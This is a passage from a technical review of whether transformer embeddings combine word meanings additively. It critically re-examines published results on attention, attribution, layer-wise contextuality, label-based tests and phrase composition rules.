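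A theoretical analysis in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) helps to explain this result. A single attention head with word-dependent weights can solve a retrieval task of size $m$ with $m+2$ values per token, because it can select the relevant answer when the query arrives. A network with uniform attention has to store the answers to all possible queries in its vectors at once, so the number of values it needs per token grows exponentially with $m$.

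None of these experiments turned a network into a sum of word contributions. Even with constant attention, layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation that depends on the sentence, and the feed-forward steps can still make the mixed words interact. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, tested the feed-forward steps separately by replacing them with the best linear map, usually one layer at a time. In a 24-layer version of GPT-2, this raised perplexity by 1.6% to 2.5% for most layers in the first two-thirds of the network and by 12.3% for the last layer. Replacing the step in the first layer did far more damage. In the largest Pythia model tested, it raised perplexity by 513%, while replacing the step in most middle layers raised it by less than 4%.

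Balogh also asked whether particular words need the nonlinear function. A list of such words from one set of Wikipedia articles barely predicted which words needed it in another set (correlation 0.04). Whether the function mattered depended on the context, as one would expect if it combines words. These small effects on prediction are compatible with the 30% to 60% of variance left unexplained in BERT's feed-forward steps, because a large change in a vector can have little effect on the predicted next word. The additivity of a sentence vector depends on the size of the change in the vector.

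A BERT with constant attention and linear feed-forward steps would produce a role-indexed sum in fixed-position sentences, except for the divisions in layer normalisation. The experiments tested these two changes in different models and measured task performance, but not how much the sentence vectors changed. Running the thousand sentences through SBERT with constant attention, for example, would show how much of the interaction remains without word-dependent weights.

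### Similarity as a sum over pairs of words

If sentence vectors were sums of word vectors, the similarity of two sentences would also be a sum, with one term for each pair of words:

$$s\cdot s'=\sum_i\sum_j x(w_i)\cdot x(w'_j)$$

If an encoder were additive, the pair "coffee" and "tea" would add the same amount to the similarity of any two sentences where one contained "coffee" and the other "tea". *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) shows how to write the similarity as a sum over pairs of tokens for SBERT-type encoders, which are not additive.

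Their method starts from a neutral input made of padding tokens and moves in small steps to the actual sentence. At each step it measures how strongly the sentence vector responds to a small change in each token, then averages these responses over all the steps. Combining the averages for the two sentences gives one number for each pair of tokens, and these numbers add up to the model's similarity score. An additive encoder's response to "coffee" would depend only on that word, but SBERT's can depend on the whole sentence, so the number for a pair of tokens is valid only for the two sentences being compared.

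The exact version requires changing the encoder so that it gives the neutral input a vector of zeros and compares sentences by dot product instead of cosine. After retraining with these changes, the best encoder, based on MPNet, scored 1.7 points lower than its ordinary counterpart on a standard similarity benchmark.

Möller and colleagues analysed a thousand sentence pairs. The 5% of token pairs with the largest contributions added up to 77% of the similarity score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. To keep the standard deviation within 5%, they had to include at least 78% of the token pairs. Nouns and verbs were prominent among the largest contributions. At layer 11, 38% of the contributions were negative, meaning those token pairs lowered the similarity score. In one example, the word "poorly" had this effect. In another, the method matched "not" and "good"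 in one sentence with "bad" in the other.

A perfectly additive encoder would also need all the pairs, as the formula shows, so the large number of relevant pairs is not evidence of interaction. The match between "not … good" and "bad" is more suggestive, but the numbers in that example are for the vectors at layer nine, where the vector at "good" can already contain information from "not". Tracing the numbers back to the words themselves takes far more computation. For the MPNet encoder, the results for the lower layers had not converged even after 2,500 steps.

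According to the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a 2024 version of the method gives approximate results for any existing encoder without retraining, and these correlate well enough with the exact ones. For models that compare a text with an image, *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) masks combinations of words and image patches, then explains the similarities with a constant, a term for each word or patch, and a term for each pair. Some of these pairs are two words from the same text, which Möller's method does not cover. If the text vector were a sum and masking a word only removed its part, the dot product with a fixed image vector would contain no word–word terms. But the masking method explains cosine similarity, which divides by the length of the text vector, and this division can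 produce word–word terms even when the vector is a perfect sum.

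## How additivity changes with layer, training and pooling

If a word's vector changed completely from one sentence to the next, fixed word contributions would be unlikely to reproduce sentence vectors at all. Several groups have measured how much word vectors change between sentences at each layer. Some of the best-known figures are weaker evidence against additivity than they first appear.

### How far a word's vector moves

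*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* measures self-similarity, the average cosine between a word's vectors in different sentences minus the average cosine between random words. In BERT, this score falls in higher layers, so the vectors there depend more on context. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" have some of the lowest scores in the models tested, although they are hardly ambiguous. The variety of a word's contexts therefore seems to affect the score more than its number of senses does.

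The paper's most striking figure is that a single static vector can explain, on average, less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual vectors, in every layer. To get this figure, one collects all the vectors of a word in a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$, from largest to smallest, and computes

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

The measure is the largest share of the total squared length that lies along any single direction. The paper subtracts the same measure for a random collection of words and concludes that static vectors would be a poor replacement for contextual ones.

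*Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, 2024) splits the average squared length of a word's vectors across contexts into the squared length of their mean and the spread around that mean. In the middle layer of the smaller BERT, the mean accounts for 404.5 of 485.6 (83%) for "winked" and 239.9 of 494.1 (49%) for "once". These percentages are the share of the squared length that a fixed vector for each word captures.

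The best single direction fits at least as well as the direction of the mean, so the ratio above should be at least 83% and 49% for these two words. Yet the 2019 paper reports an average below 5% for BERT, even before subtracting the figure for random words. The calculation probably removed each word's mean first, as principal component analysis normally does. If so, the low average shows only that a word's vectors scatter around their mean in many directions, with no dominant one. It doesn't measure the size of the scatter relative to the mean, which is what matters when replacing contextual vectors with a static one.

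BERT's vectors share a large offset, so a word's mean vector is only partly specific to that word. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira therefore also divided the squared length of about 12 million token vectors into three parts: the shared offset, the differences between the means of different words, and the spread of each word's vectors around their mean. In deeper layers, the offset makes up a larger share, and the spread within words grows relative to the differences between words. This supports the finding that higher layers are more contextual, without relying on cosines.

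The cosines have a serious weakness, because a few coordinates can dominate them. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) splits the cosine into a sum of 768 terms, one for each coordinate of the vectors. In BERT's eleventh layer, a single coordinate supplied 88% of the average cosine between random tokens. Cosines computed without it explained only 5% of the variation in the original cosines. The dominant coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input, and they affected the model's predictions much less than they affected the cosines.

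Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the self-similarity measurements without the five most dominant coordinates. They found that a word's vectors were still clearly more alike than those of random words in every layer of every model tested, and concluded that information about word identity is preserved up to the top layer. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) reached a similar conclusion by matching BERT's contextual vectors with the input tokens they came from. The vectors stayed close to their inputs up to layer 4. The matching success rate then declined steadily, but most tokens remained identifiable in every layer.

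Some of the movement is unrelated to meaning. Mickus and colleagues showed that the residual connections carry part of BERT's segment vectors, which mark the first and second sentence of an input, through to the output. Using novels and other books, they then compared each word's vectors in first sentences with its vectors in second sentences. Each group of vectors was closer to its own average than to the other group's. But this result was guaranteed, because a group's average always has the smallest mean squared distance to its members. Dividing the vectors at random would also produce a gap, and a larger one for rare words, as in their data.

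Their benchmark results are better evidence of a practical effect. They summed BERT's token vectors for each sentence, then compared the cosine between the two sums in each pair with human ratings, using two collections of sentence pairs. The correlations fell from 0.48 and 0.59 when BERT processed each sentence alone to 0.36 and 0.37 when it processed both sentences of a pair together. Segment vectors may be only part of the reason, because joint input also changes the positions of the second sentence's tokens and lets tokens in each sentence attend to the other.

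The segment mark doesn't affect additivity in sentence encoders, because each sentence enters alone and the mark, which is always the same, becomes part of the constant $b$ in the formula for a sum. Position is a bigger problem in ordinary text, where a longer subject shifts every later word. A word's contribution can then change with the number of words before it, even if it doesn't depend on which words they are.

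### Labels instead of words

The most detailed data on layers and training come from the 2025 study by Guo and colleagues. They used 2,458 sentences from a collection of dialogues with digital assistants. Each sentence has three or four labels from a list of 47, and the labels occur in 90 combinations. For example, "Can you find me an Adventure movie playing at AMC NewPark in Newark?" has the labels "location", "theater name" and "genre".

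The sentence vectors came from three models: a six-layer SBERT encoder called MiniLM, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The analysis of the first two began with canonical correlation analysis, which finds a weighted sum of the labels and a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates that correlate as strongly as possible across sentences. The correlations were higher than with shuffled labels ($p<0.01$), so the vectors contain linear information about the labels. The labels could still interact strongly, because a label can be linearly detectable in the vector while also changing the effects of other labels.

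Guo and colleagues tested additivity as in the 2023 experiment on the thousand sentences. The important difference is that they averaged the vectors of all sentences with the same combination of labels before fitting anything. They then fitted one vector per label and predicted each of the 90 averages from the other 89. They also counted how often the right average was among the five closest to the prediction.

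With this design, the results could show a good fit even if words interact strongly inside the sentences. "Location" covers Newark and every other place in the data, and a combination contains about 27 sentences on average. If the parts of those sentence vectors that the labels don't describe are unrelated, averaging 27 vectors removes about 96% of those parts' squared length. Most of the differences between individual words, and many of their interactions, therefore disappear before the test begins.

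A bad fit would be just as hard to interpret. The labels omit much of a sentence's content, such as whether the speaker is asking a question or making a booking, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that missing or badly defined components can cause failures. They also note that a theatre's name can reveal its location, in which case the two labels overlap. There are also only 90 averages from which to estimate 47 label vectors, so an average's error could roughly double when it is left out of the fit (a factor of 90/43, if the labels are linearly independent and all the averages have equal influence on the fit). In the grid of a thousand sentences, the increase was 2.9%.

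The results for the final layers are below. The error ratios, here and in the next two tables, are this report's calculation from the published cosines, with 0 for a perfect sum and 1 for a result no better than shuffled labels. (The appendix of the 2025 paper has an equivalent score for the layers and training stages, equal to 1 minus the error ratio.)

| Model | Real cosine | Shuffled cosine | Error ratio | Right average in top five |
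|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT (MiniLM) | 0.776 | 0.487 | 0.44 | 59% |
| OpenAI | 0.775 | 0.494 | 0.44 | 57% |
| Llama 2 | 0.936 | 0.815 | 0.35 | 52% |

Shuffled labels put the right average in the top five only 4% to 5% of the time, so the labels clearly have some regular effect in all three models. But an error ratio of 0.44 is far from a perfect sum. Guo and colleagues describe Llama's improvement over shuffling as less substantial, which is true of the raw difference between the cosines. However, Llama has the lowest error ratio of the three models as well as the lowest retrieval rate, so it would be rash to rank the models on these figures. If a few coordinates dominate Llama's cosines, as they do in other language models, its error ratio may mostly reflect how well the labels predict those coordinates.

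### From the first layer to the last

Guo and colleagues ran the same test on every layer of the SBERT encoder, with mean pooling throughout:

| Layer | Real cosine | Shuffled cosine | Error ratio | Right average in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 0.889 | 0.781 | 0.51 | 59% |
| 1 | 0.937 | 0.867 | 0.48 | 57% |
| 2 | 0.940 | 0.858 | 0.42 | 61% |
| 3 | 0.940 | 0.833 | 0.36 | 64% |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.830 | 0.35 | 66% |
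| 5 | 0.941 | 0.827 | 0.34 | 62% |
| 6 | 0.776 | 0.487 | 0.44 | 59% |

The real cosine hardly changes from layer 1 to layer 5, but the error ratio falls from 0.48 to 0.34. The paper concludes that additive compositionality increases through the layers, then declines at the top.

Layer 0 has the worst error ratio in the table, 0.51, even though it is nearly a perfect sum of word contributions. It is the average of the starting vectors, so only the effects of position, sentence length and scaling keep it from being an exact sum. The improvement in later layers must therefore have some cause other than word contributions becoming more separable.

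A plausible cause is that the layers make words of the same category more alike. At the input, "Newark" has its own vector, and the average for a combination depends on which places occur in its sentences. If later layers add a common "this is a place" component to all such names, the label "location" will have a more regular effect. Attention could add this component by using the surrounding words, and interactions between words would then make the labels more additive. Fitting vectors for words and for labels to the same sentences in each layer could test this explanation.

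The drop at layer 6 has at least two possible explanations. Guo and colleagues suggest that the last layer specialises in the training task. Similarity training acts directly on this layer's output and rewards the encoder for separating sentences with different meanings. The fall in the shuffled cosine from 0.83 to 0.49 is a sign that the vectors have spread out. Much of the new variation may reflect details that the labels don't cover, such as the name of the film. This would raise the error ratio even if every word made a fixed contribution.

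### From an untrained network to a trained one

For the effect of training, Guo and colleagues turned to the MultiBERTs, a set of BERT models whose developers published copies from different stages of training. Here they used the [CLS] vector:

| Training steps | Real cosine | Shuffled cosine | Error ratio | Right average in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.98 | 44% |
| 20,000 | 0.879 | 0.772 | 0.53 | 55% |
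| 40,000 | 0.877 | 0.772 | 0.54 | 48% |
| 100,000 | 0.920 | 0.832 | 0.48 | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.955 | 0.915 | 0.53 | 44% |
| 2,000,000 | 0.954 | 0.909 | 0.51 | 48% |

By the error ratios, compositionality improves greatly in the first 20,000 training steps, 1% of the total, and shows no clear trend after that. The paper instead describes a steady increase, citing the real cosine and the squared error. The real cosine rises later mainly because all the vectors become more alike, which also raises the shuffled cosine. The squared error depends on how widely the vectors are spread, so it isn't a better guide. It more than doubled in the first 20,000 steps, from 29.39 to 65.46, even though the fit improved most relative to shuffled labels during that period.

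The untrained network has the highest cosine in the table and the worst error ratio. Its vectors are almost identical for all sentences, so any prediction has a cosine of about 0.988. Yet the right average ranks in the top five 44% of the time, as often as it does after a million training steps. Retrieval can succeed because the vectors still vary with the input words, and sentences with the same labels tend to share words. This variation is tiny compared with the part that all the vectors share, but it can be enough to rank 90 candidates.

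Retrieval is ten times better than chance even though the error ratio is 0.98, which is harder to explain. A few combinations with very unusual vectors may dominate the average cosine error, while every combination counts equally in retrieval. In any case, a retrieval rate of around 50% is poor evidence that training taught BERT to combine meanings by addition. The SBERT results support the same caution, since the retrieval rate is 59% at both the input layer and the last layer.

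These tables don't isolate the effect of pooling. The SBERT encoder has six layers, mean pooling and similarity training, while the MultiBERTs have none of these, and any of these differences could contribute to the gap between error ratios of 0.44 and 0.51. [CLS] vectors might be less additive because a word can reach the [CLS] position only through attention, whose weights depend on the other words. With mean pooling, every word's own vector also enters the average directly through the residual connections. Computing both kinds of vector from the same MultiBERT copies would be a simple way to test this.

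### How much each word counts

Pooling does have a measurable effect on how much weight each word receives. Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words*, estimated each word's contribution with a version of the small-step method that Möller and colleagues used for pairs of words. They compared the size of the contribution with the word's information gain:

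$$\mathrm{KL}(w)=\sum_{w'}P(w'\mid w)\,\log\frac{P(w'\mid w)}{P(w')}$$

Here $P(w')$ is the overall frequency of the word $w'$, and $P(w'\mid w)$ is its frequency in sentences that contain $w$. The word "the" has a low information gain because sentences with "the" contain much the same words as other sentences. Topical words such as "guitar" have a higher gain.

Kurita and colleagues ran a regression of contribution on information gain for 3,000 sentences, before and after training to compare sentences. The slope measures how strongly the encoder favours informative words, and $R^2$ is the share of variation in the contributions that information gain explains. Both are multiplied by 100:

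| Network and pooling | Slope before | Slope after | $R^2$ before | $R^2$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, [CLS] (to SimCSE) | 0.2 | 17.3 | 0.0 | 32.4 |
| BERT, mean (to SBERT) | 7.9 | 16.1 | 24.4 | 22.9 |
| RoBERTa, mean | 5.5 | 24.0 | 4.2 | 31.4 |
| MPNet, mean | −2.6 | 21.0 | 0.6 | 21.6 |

In unmodified BERT, a word's weight in the [CLS] vector is unrelated to its information gain, whereas the averaged vector already gives more weight to informative words. After training to compare sentences, all the encoders weight informative words much more heavily than uninformative ones. The slope doubles from averaged BERT to SBERT but $R^2$ does not rise, so SBERT has a steeper relationship between weight and information gain, but not a tighter one.

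A sentence vector can weight words differently and still be a sum of fixed word vectors. If "guitar" always counts three times as much as "is", the encoder has a longer fixed vector for "guitar". Additivity fails only if the weight of "guitar" changes with the rest of the sentence. Information gain, a fixed property of each word, explains less than a third of the variation in the contributions. Some of the rest may come from other fixed properties, such as part of speech, and some from context. Comparing the contributions of the same word in different sentences would separate the two.

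Kurita and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that this weighting should arise from contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of similar sentences together and pushes others apart. Words that are informative about the rest of their sentence help to identify which sentences belong together. But Kurita and colleagues leave contextualisation out of this argument, so it applies to an encoder with fixed word vectors, and the evidence that real encoders behave similarly has to come from the experiments.

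### What survives in a bag of static vectors

Another approach is to build the best possible sum and measure how much of an encoder's performance it retains. Wada and colleagues did this with GTE-base, a sentence encoder built on BERT. They gave each of 150,000 words a static vector by averaging the encoder's output vectors for that word across 100 sentences. They then represented each of 100,000 sentences as the average of its words' static vectors and found the directions in which these averages varied most. They discarded the first seven directions and kept the next 256. Finally, they adjusted the static vectors to make the similarities between averaged sentences match those computed by GTE-base.

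The result is a pure sum, apart from scaling. The table compares it with its teacher and with fastText, an older set of static vectors. The first column is the mean over ten collections of similarity ratings (this report's calculation), and the others are averages from a large benchmark of text-embedding tasks:

| Model | Similarity ratings | 33 sentence-level data sets | All 56 data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
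| GTE-base | 82.0 | 71.5 | 64.1 |
| Static vectors distilled from it | 75.9 | 63.8 | 52.0 |
| fastText | 62.8 | 53.7 | 43.1 |

On similarity ratings, the distilled vectors close about two-thirds of the gap between fastText and GTE-base. The remaining loss is only 3.3 points for sentences from biomedical texts. It is largest, at 11.4 points, on SICK-R, where a sum would be expected to do worst because the collection was designed to evaluate compositional models. The loss is also larger on the benchmark that includes longer documents than on its sentence-level part.

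These scores are evidence that a good sum of word vectors is nearly enough for most everyday similarity judgements. They don't measure how closely the sums reproduce GTE-base's vectors, because the sums were trained only to match its similarities between sentences and have a third as many dimensions.

The first of the discarded directions in the English vectors separated casual words such as "haha" and "omg" from words such as "manufacturers". Its values had a correlation of −0.63 with people's formality ratings of 960 emails. Style therefore accounts for much of the variation between averaged sentences, although it contributes little to most judgements of meaning. As with BERT's dominant coordinates, a test that weighs all variation equally may largely measure something other than meaning.

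Wada and colleagues also found that their procedure makes the vectors of articles, prepositions and numerals much shorter relative to those of proper nouns, which are the longest. A static model can thus store in its vector lengths the kind of word weighting that Kurita's group found in sentence encoders.

### Contextual words in additive sentences

BERT's word vectors depend heavily on context, yet sums of fixed contributions fit the thousand SBERT sentences well. The encoder's averaging over each sentence explains little of this, because it shrinks the differences between words as much as it shrinks the effects of context.

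Suppose that a token's vector is the sum of three parts at right angles to each other: a shared part with squared length 4, a word part with squared length 3, and a context part with squared length 3. A fixed vector for the word then has a cosine of 0.84 with the token's vector and explains half of the variation around the shared part. Averaging nine such tokens with unrelated word and context parts leaves the shared part's squared length at 4 but shrinks the other two to 0.33 each. The cosine rises to 0.96, but the fixed vectors still explain only half of the variation.

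In real sentences, averaging may preserve the context parts better than the word parts. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* found that in every layer of BERT, the vectors of words in the same sentence are more alike than those of random words. If context shifts the vectors of all the words in a sentence in a similar direction, the average will preserve that shift.

The two findings are compatible because tokens can mix without interacting, as they did under uniform attention. Take three unrelated word vectors $c$, $s$ and $m$, for "cat", "sat" and "mat", that vary by the same amount from word to word, and let a layer replace the vector at each position with $(c+s+m)/3$. Across sentences with different subjects, verbs and objects, two-thirds of the variation in the subject's vector now comes from the verb and object. That vector is extremely contextual by the measures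 at the start of this section, but the sentence average is exactly $(c+s+m)/3$, so a sum of word vectors fits it perfectly.

A fitted word vector therefore differs from the average contextual vector at the word's own position. The fitted vector for "cat" also includes what "cat" adds, on average, to the vectors at "the", "sat" and "mat". This may also help to explain why the vector at "the" changes so much. In a fixed template, "the" occurs in every sentence, and any regular change that "cat" makes to its vector counts towards the contribution of "cat".

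The distillation results are consistent with this. Wada and colleagues averaged the contextual vectors at each word's position, and the resulting static vectors scored 44.2 on the whole benchmark. Removing the strongest directions and keeping 256 of the rest raised the score to 49.9, and fitting the vectors to whole-sentence similarities raised it to 52.0. Plain averages are evidently not the best word vectors to sum, although part of the gain comes from discarding style.

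The effect of context is evidence against additivity only to the extent that it depends on particular combinations of words. That part made up an estimated 9% or 29% of the variation in the thousand sentences. But each noun in those sentences appeared with only ten verbs, in one grammatical frame, whereas the measurements of self-similarity used ordinary sentences with far more varied contexts. The share could well be larger in ordinary sentences, and neither the label averages nor the similarity benchmarks can measure it. Measuring it would require fitting word vectors directly to individual sentences of ordinary text, with enough repeated word pairs to separate interactions from the effects of rare words and sentence length.

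## Two-word phrases, compounds and idioms: addition against other ways of combining vectors

Interactions between words are easier to study in two-word phrases than in ordinary sentences. A researcher can feed "red", "ball" and "red ball" to an encoder separately and look for a rule that turns the first two vectors into the third. Most studies of phrases therefore test standalone word vectors, and a rule may fail only because a single word is an unusual input for the encoder. Phrases also include cases where addition should fail, such as "guinea pig", whose meaning can't be worked out from "guinea" and "pig".

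### Six rules for combining two vectors

*How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, by Aishik Nagar and colleagues, compares six rules. Let $u$ be the vector of the first word and $v$ the vector of the second:

| Rule | Predicted vector |
|---|---|
| Addition | $u+v$ |
| Weighted addition | $\alpha u+\beta v$ |
| Product | $u\odot v$ |
| Dilation | $(u\cdot u)\,v+(\lambda-1)(u\cdot v)\,u$ |
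| Ridge regression | $Au+Bv+c$ |
| Small neural network | $W_3\,g(W_2\,g(W_1[u;v]))$ |

The numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\lambda$, the matrices and the constant $c$ come from fitting the rule to examples. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large entries in $A$ and $B$, which reduces overfitting. The network's input is the two vectors joined end to end, and its function $g$ replaces negative numbers with 0. The formula leaves out the network's biases.

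Addition, weighted addition and regression keep the words' contributions separate. In regression, the first word contributes $Au$ whatever the second word is, so this rule is a role-indexed sum with one linear map for each position. The product and dilation make the words interact, and the network can too. Dilation stretches the part of $v$ that points along $u$ by a factor of $\lambda$, then rescales the result. This would let "red" emphasise whatever in the vector for "ball" relates to colour.

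Different rules for combining vectors can produce vectors that point in the same direction. With $u=(2,1)$, $v=(1,3)$ and $\lambda=2$, dilation gives (15, 20), which is five times the sum (3, 4).

### Real and invented compounds

Nagar and colleagues tested the rules on 8,956 English compounds written as one word, such as "bookstore" and "hamstring". They used embedding models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, and the [CLS] vector of unmodified BERT. For each compound they computed the cosine between the predicted and the real vector. For comparison, they took the cosines between 1,000 random pairs of compounds, such as "bookstore" and "seashell", and measured how far the two distributions of cosines diverge. A divergence of 0 means that the distributions are the same. The table gives the average cosine, with the divergence in brackets:

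| Rule | Google | Mistral | OpenAI | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.852 (0.824) | 0.854 (0.829) | 0.609 (0.819) | 0.891 (0.289) |
| Weighted addition | 0.854 (0.824) | 0.856 (0.829) | 0.609 (0.819) | 0.891 (0.294) |
| Product | −0.038 | −0.042 | 0.001 | −0.610 |
| Dilation | 0.854 (0.824) | 0.856 (0.829) | 0.607 (0.818) | 0.891 (0.293) |
| Ridge regression | 0.922 (0.829) | 0.914 (0.831) | 0.767 (0.830) | 0.932 (0.501) |
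| Neural network | 0.865 (0.827) | 0.854 (0.829) | 0.673 (0.825) | 0.932 (0.496) |

With addition, BERT has the highest cosine of the four models and by far the lowest divergence. Its vectors share such a large offset that unrelated compounds also have high cosines with each other. In the newer models, a compound is much closer to the sum of its parts than to another compound.

The divergence can't be used to rank the rules within the newer models, because those models' scores are almost at the maximum. Common software returns the square root of this divergence, computed with natural logarithms, so the highest possible value is $\sqrt{\ln 2}$, or 0.833. If the published scores are these square roots, squaring them and dividing by the squared maximum puts BERT at 12% of the maximum divergence for addition and 36% for regression, while the newer models reach about 97% or more with either rule.

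The random pairs are also an easy baseline to beat, because each compares the vectors of two real compounds. A stricter, shuffled baseline would compare the sum for one compound with the real vector of another. Adding two vectors cancels some of what is particular to each, so the sum lies closer than a single vector to the direction all the vectors share, and has a higher cosine with other compounds' vectors. The constant $c$ in ridge regression can also supply this shared direction, so some of BERT's gain from 0.891 to 0.932 may come from the constant rather than from a better account of how the words combine.

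Dilation does as well as addition, but this is weak evidence for interaction, because the fitting procedure seems to have made dilation approximate a sum. For Google's model, the fitted $\lambda$ was 3.1. If the vectors have length 1, the prediction is then $v+2.1(u\cdot v)u$, which equals $u+v$ when the two words have a cosine of about 0.47.

An earlier search over $\lambda$, limited to values up to 1, is more informative. The best value was 1 for every model, which removes the second term of the formula and leaves a multiple of $v$. The reported cosines for this version should therefore compare the compound with its second word alone: 0.751 for Google, 0.762 for Mistral, 0.485 for OpenAI and 0.875 for BERT. Adding the first word raises the cosine by about 0.1 in the newer models but by only 0.016 in BERT.

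The product fails in every case, but partly for a reason unrelated to meaning. Multiplying two negative entries gives a positive one, so the product reverses the sign of any negative entry that all the vectors share. BERT's −0.610 is expected if its largest shared entries are negative. Subtracting the mean vector first would test multiplication more fairly.

People rated how predictable each compound's meaning is from its parts, and these ratings provide a check that doesn't depend on the random pairs. If the vectors reflect meaning, addition should fit best for the most predictable compounds. The correlation between fit and rated predictability was 0.28 for Google, 0.23 for OpenAI, 0.22 for Mistral and −0.11 for BERT. Even in the newer models, predictability accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in how well addition fits.

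Nagar and colleagues then recombined the parts of real compounds into 10,000 invented ones, such as "zoodough" and "hemnut". In Mistral's model, addition scored 0.862 on the invented compounds and 0.854 on the real ones. In BERT, the cosine rose from 0.891 to 0.919, while the divergence stayed low (0.274 against 0.289). Nagar and colleagues conclude that compositionality comes from the models' architecture, not their training.

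The result supports a narrower conclusion, that a model can place a compound near the sum of its parts without having seen it. A rule learned from training text would also apply to new compounds, just as a learned plural ending applies to new nouns. Crediting the architecture would require keeping it constant while varying the training, or testing it untrained, and this study did neither. The study also attributes BERT's low scores partly to the masked-word training task. Trager and colleagues tested CLIP both untrained and trained, and their results suggest that architecture and training both matter.

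Tokenisation is a further complication, because the tokeniser usually splits an unfamiliar compound into pieces. If it splits "zoodough" into "zoo" and "dough", the network receives nearly the same input as it does for the two separate words, so a vector near their sum is less surprising. But the tokeniser may split the word elsewhere. Jenkins, Miletić and Schulte im Walde (2023), in *To Split or Not to Split*, point out that tokenisers often cut German compounds into units that have no meaning. *Probing BERT for German Compound Semantics* (2025) avoids this problem by forcing splits between the true parts. The same control could show how much the result for invented compounds depends on where the tokeniser splits them.

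Addition also worked well in the newer models on 625 phrases that combine 25 adjectives with 25 nouns, such as "red ball". In the Google and Mistral models, the sum of "red" and "ball" was closer to "red ball" than the paraphrase "ball is red-colored" was. Only "red-colored ball" was closer. BERT's cosine on these phrases was 0.838, lower than on compounds, yet its divergence was higher, at 0.542. Because the phrases form a complete grid, the least-squares method could separate true interaction from the peculiarities of standalone vectors, but the study used only standalone vectors.

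### Two words in a list

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested addition on 5,000 pairs of an object and a background, such as "bird" and "swamp". Their main focus was the image-text models CLIP and SigLIP 2, which received inputs of the form "a photo of a bird, swamp". BERT and word2vec received only the two words. After all the vectors were scaled to length 1, the cosine between the vector of the pair and the sum of the vectors of its words was 0.79 for BERT and between 0.85 and 0.93 for the image-text models.

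They also report $s$, the average cosine between the two words of a pair, which makes it possible to estimate what an unrelated word would score. The sum of two such vectors has length $\sqrt{2+2s}$. If a third, unrelated vector also has a cosine of $s$ with each of them, its dot product with the sum is $2s$, so its cosine with the sum is

$$\frac{2s}{\sqrt{2+2s}}$$

For BERT, $s$ is 0.66, and the formula gives $1.32/1.82$, or 0.72. BERT's 0.79 is therefore only a little better than the score of a word that has nothing to do with the pair. The last two columns below apply this baseline to every model:

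| Model | Two words | Pair and sum | Unrelated word and sum | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| CLIP, ConvNeXt | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| SigLIP 2, ViT-B/16 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| SigLIP 2, ViT-L/16 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

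Zaazou and Thomas describe the image-text models as highly additive, close to word2vec, and BERT as much less additive. The error ratios support this for four of the five image-text models. The larger SigLIP 2 model does no better than BERT, because its word vectors are so alike that almost any sum would reach 0.80.

Word2vec's cosine of 0.99 is nearly automatic. Word2vec has no single vector for "bird, swamp", and the usual substitute is the average of the two word vectors, which points in the same direction as their sum. Scaling the word vectors to length 1 before adding them can explain why the cosine is 0.99 rather than 1. If two word vectors are roughly perpendicular and one is 30% longer than the other, the cosine between their sums with and without scaling is 0.99.

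This is an easy test for an additive model because two nouns separated by a comma do little to change each other's meaning, which makes BERT's result more striking. But BERT was trained on running text, so a bare pair of nouns is an unusual input, and this may explain part of the error.

### Predicting a phrase from its immediate parts

A more general approach is to choose a rule and measure how well it can possibly do. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, calls the result the tree reconstruction error. Every word $w$ gets a free vector $\eta_w$, and the chosen rule, written $*$, combines these vectors along the phrase's grammatical tree:

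$$\hat f(w)=\eta_w,\qquad \hat f(\langle a,b\rangle)=\hat f(a)*\hat f(b)$$

The method then adjusts the vectors $\eta_w$ to bring the predictions as close as possible to the encoder's actual vectors, and the remaining distance is the error. If the rule is addition and the measure is squared distance, this is the same least-squares problem that Guo and colleagues solved for the thousand sentences.

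The rule for combining vectors can be fixed in advance, like addition, or learned, like the linear transformation that *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (2020) gives as an example. Andreas warns that learned rules can lead to trivial solutions. A sufficiently flexible rule could store a separate answer for every pair of parts, giving zero error for any encoder that assigns each phrase a fixed vector. A low error is therefore informative only if the rule is simple or is tested on phrases it was not fitted to.

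Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, applied a variant to 823,000 phrases from the Penn Treebank, a collection of texts with hand-checked grammatical trees. They used the encoder's own vectors for the two immediate parts of each phrase ("green eggs" and "and ham" for "green eggs and ham") instead of free word vectors, and tested the learned rules on phrases left out of the fit. For BERT's [CLS] vectors, the best weighted sum was 12 times the left part's vector plus 20 times the right part's vector plus a constant vector.

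To correct for the shared offset, they divided the average cosine distance between prediction and real vector by the distance between the prediction and a random phrase. This is in effect the error ratio. The results for BERT were:

| Prediction | [CLS] vector | Average of token vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Left part alone | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Right part alone | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Sum of both parts | 0.47 | 0.39 |
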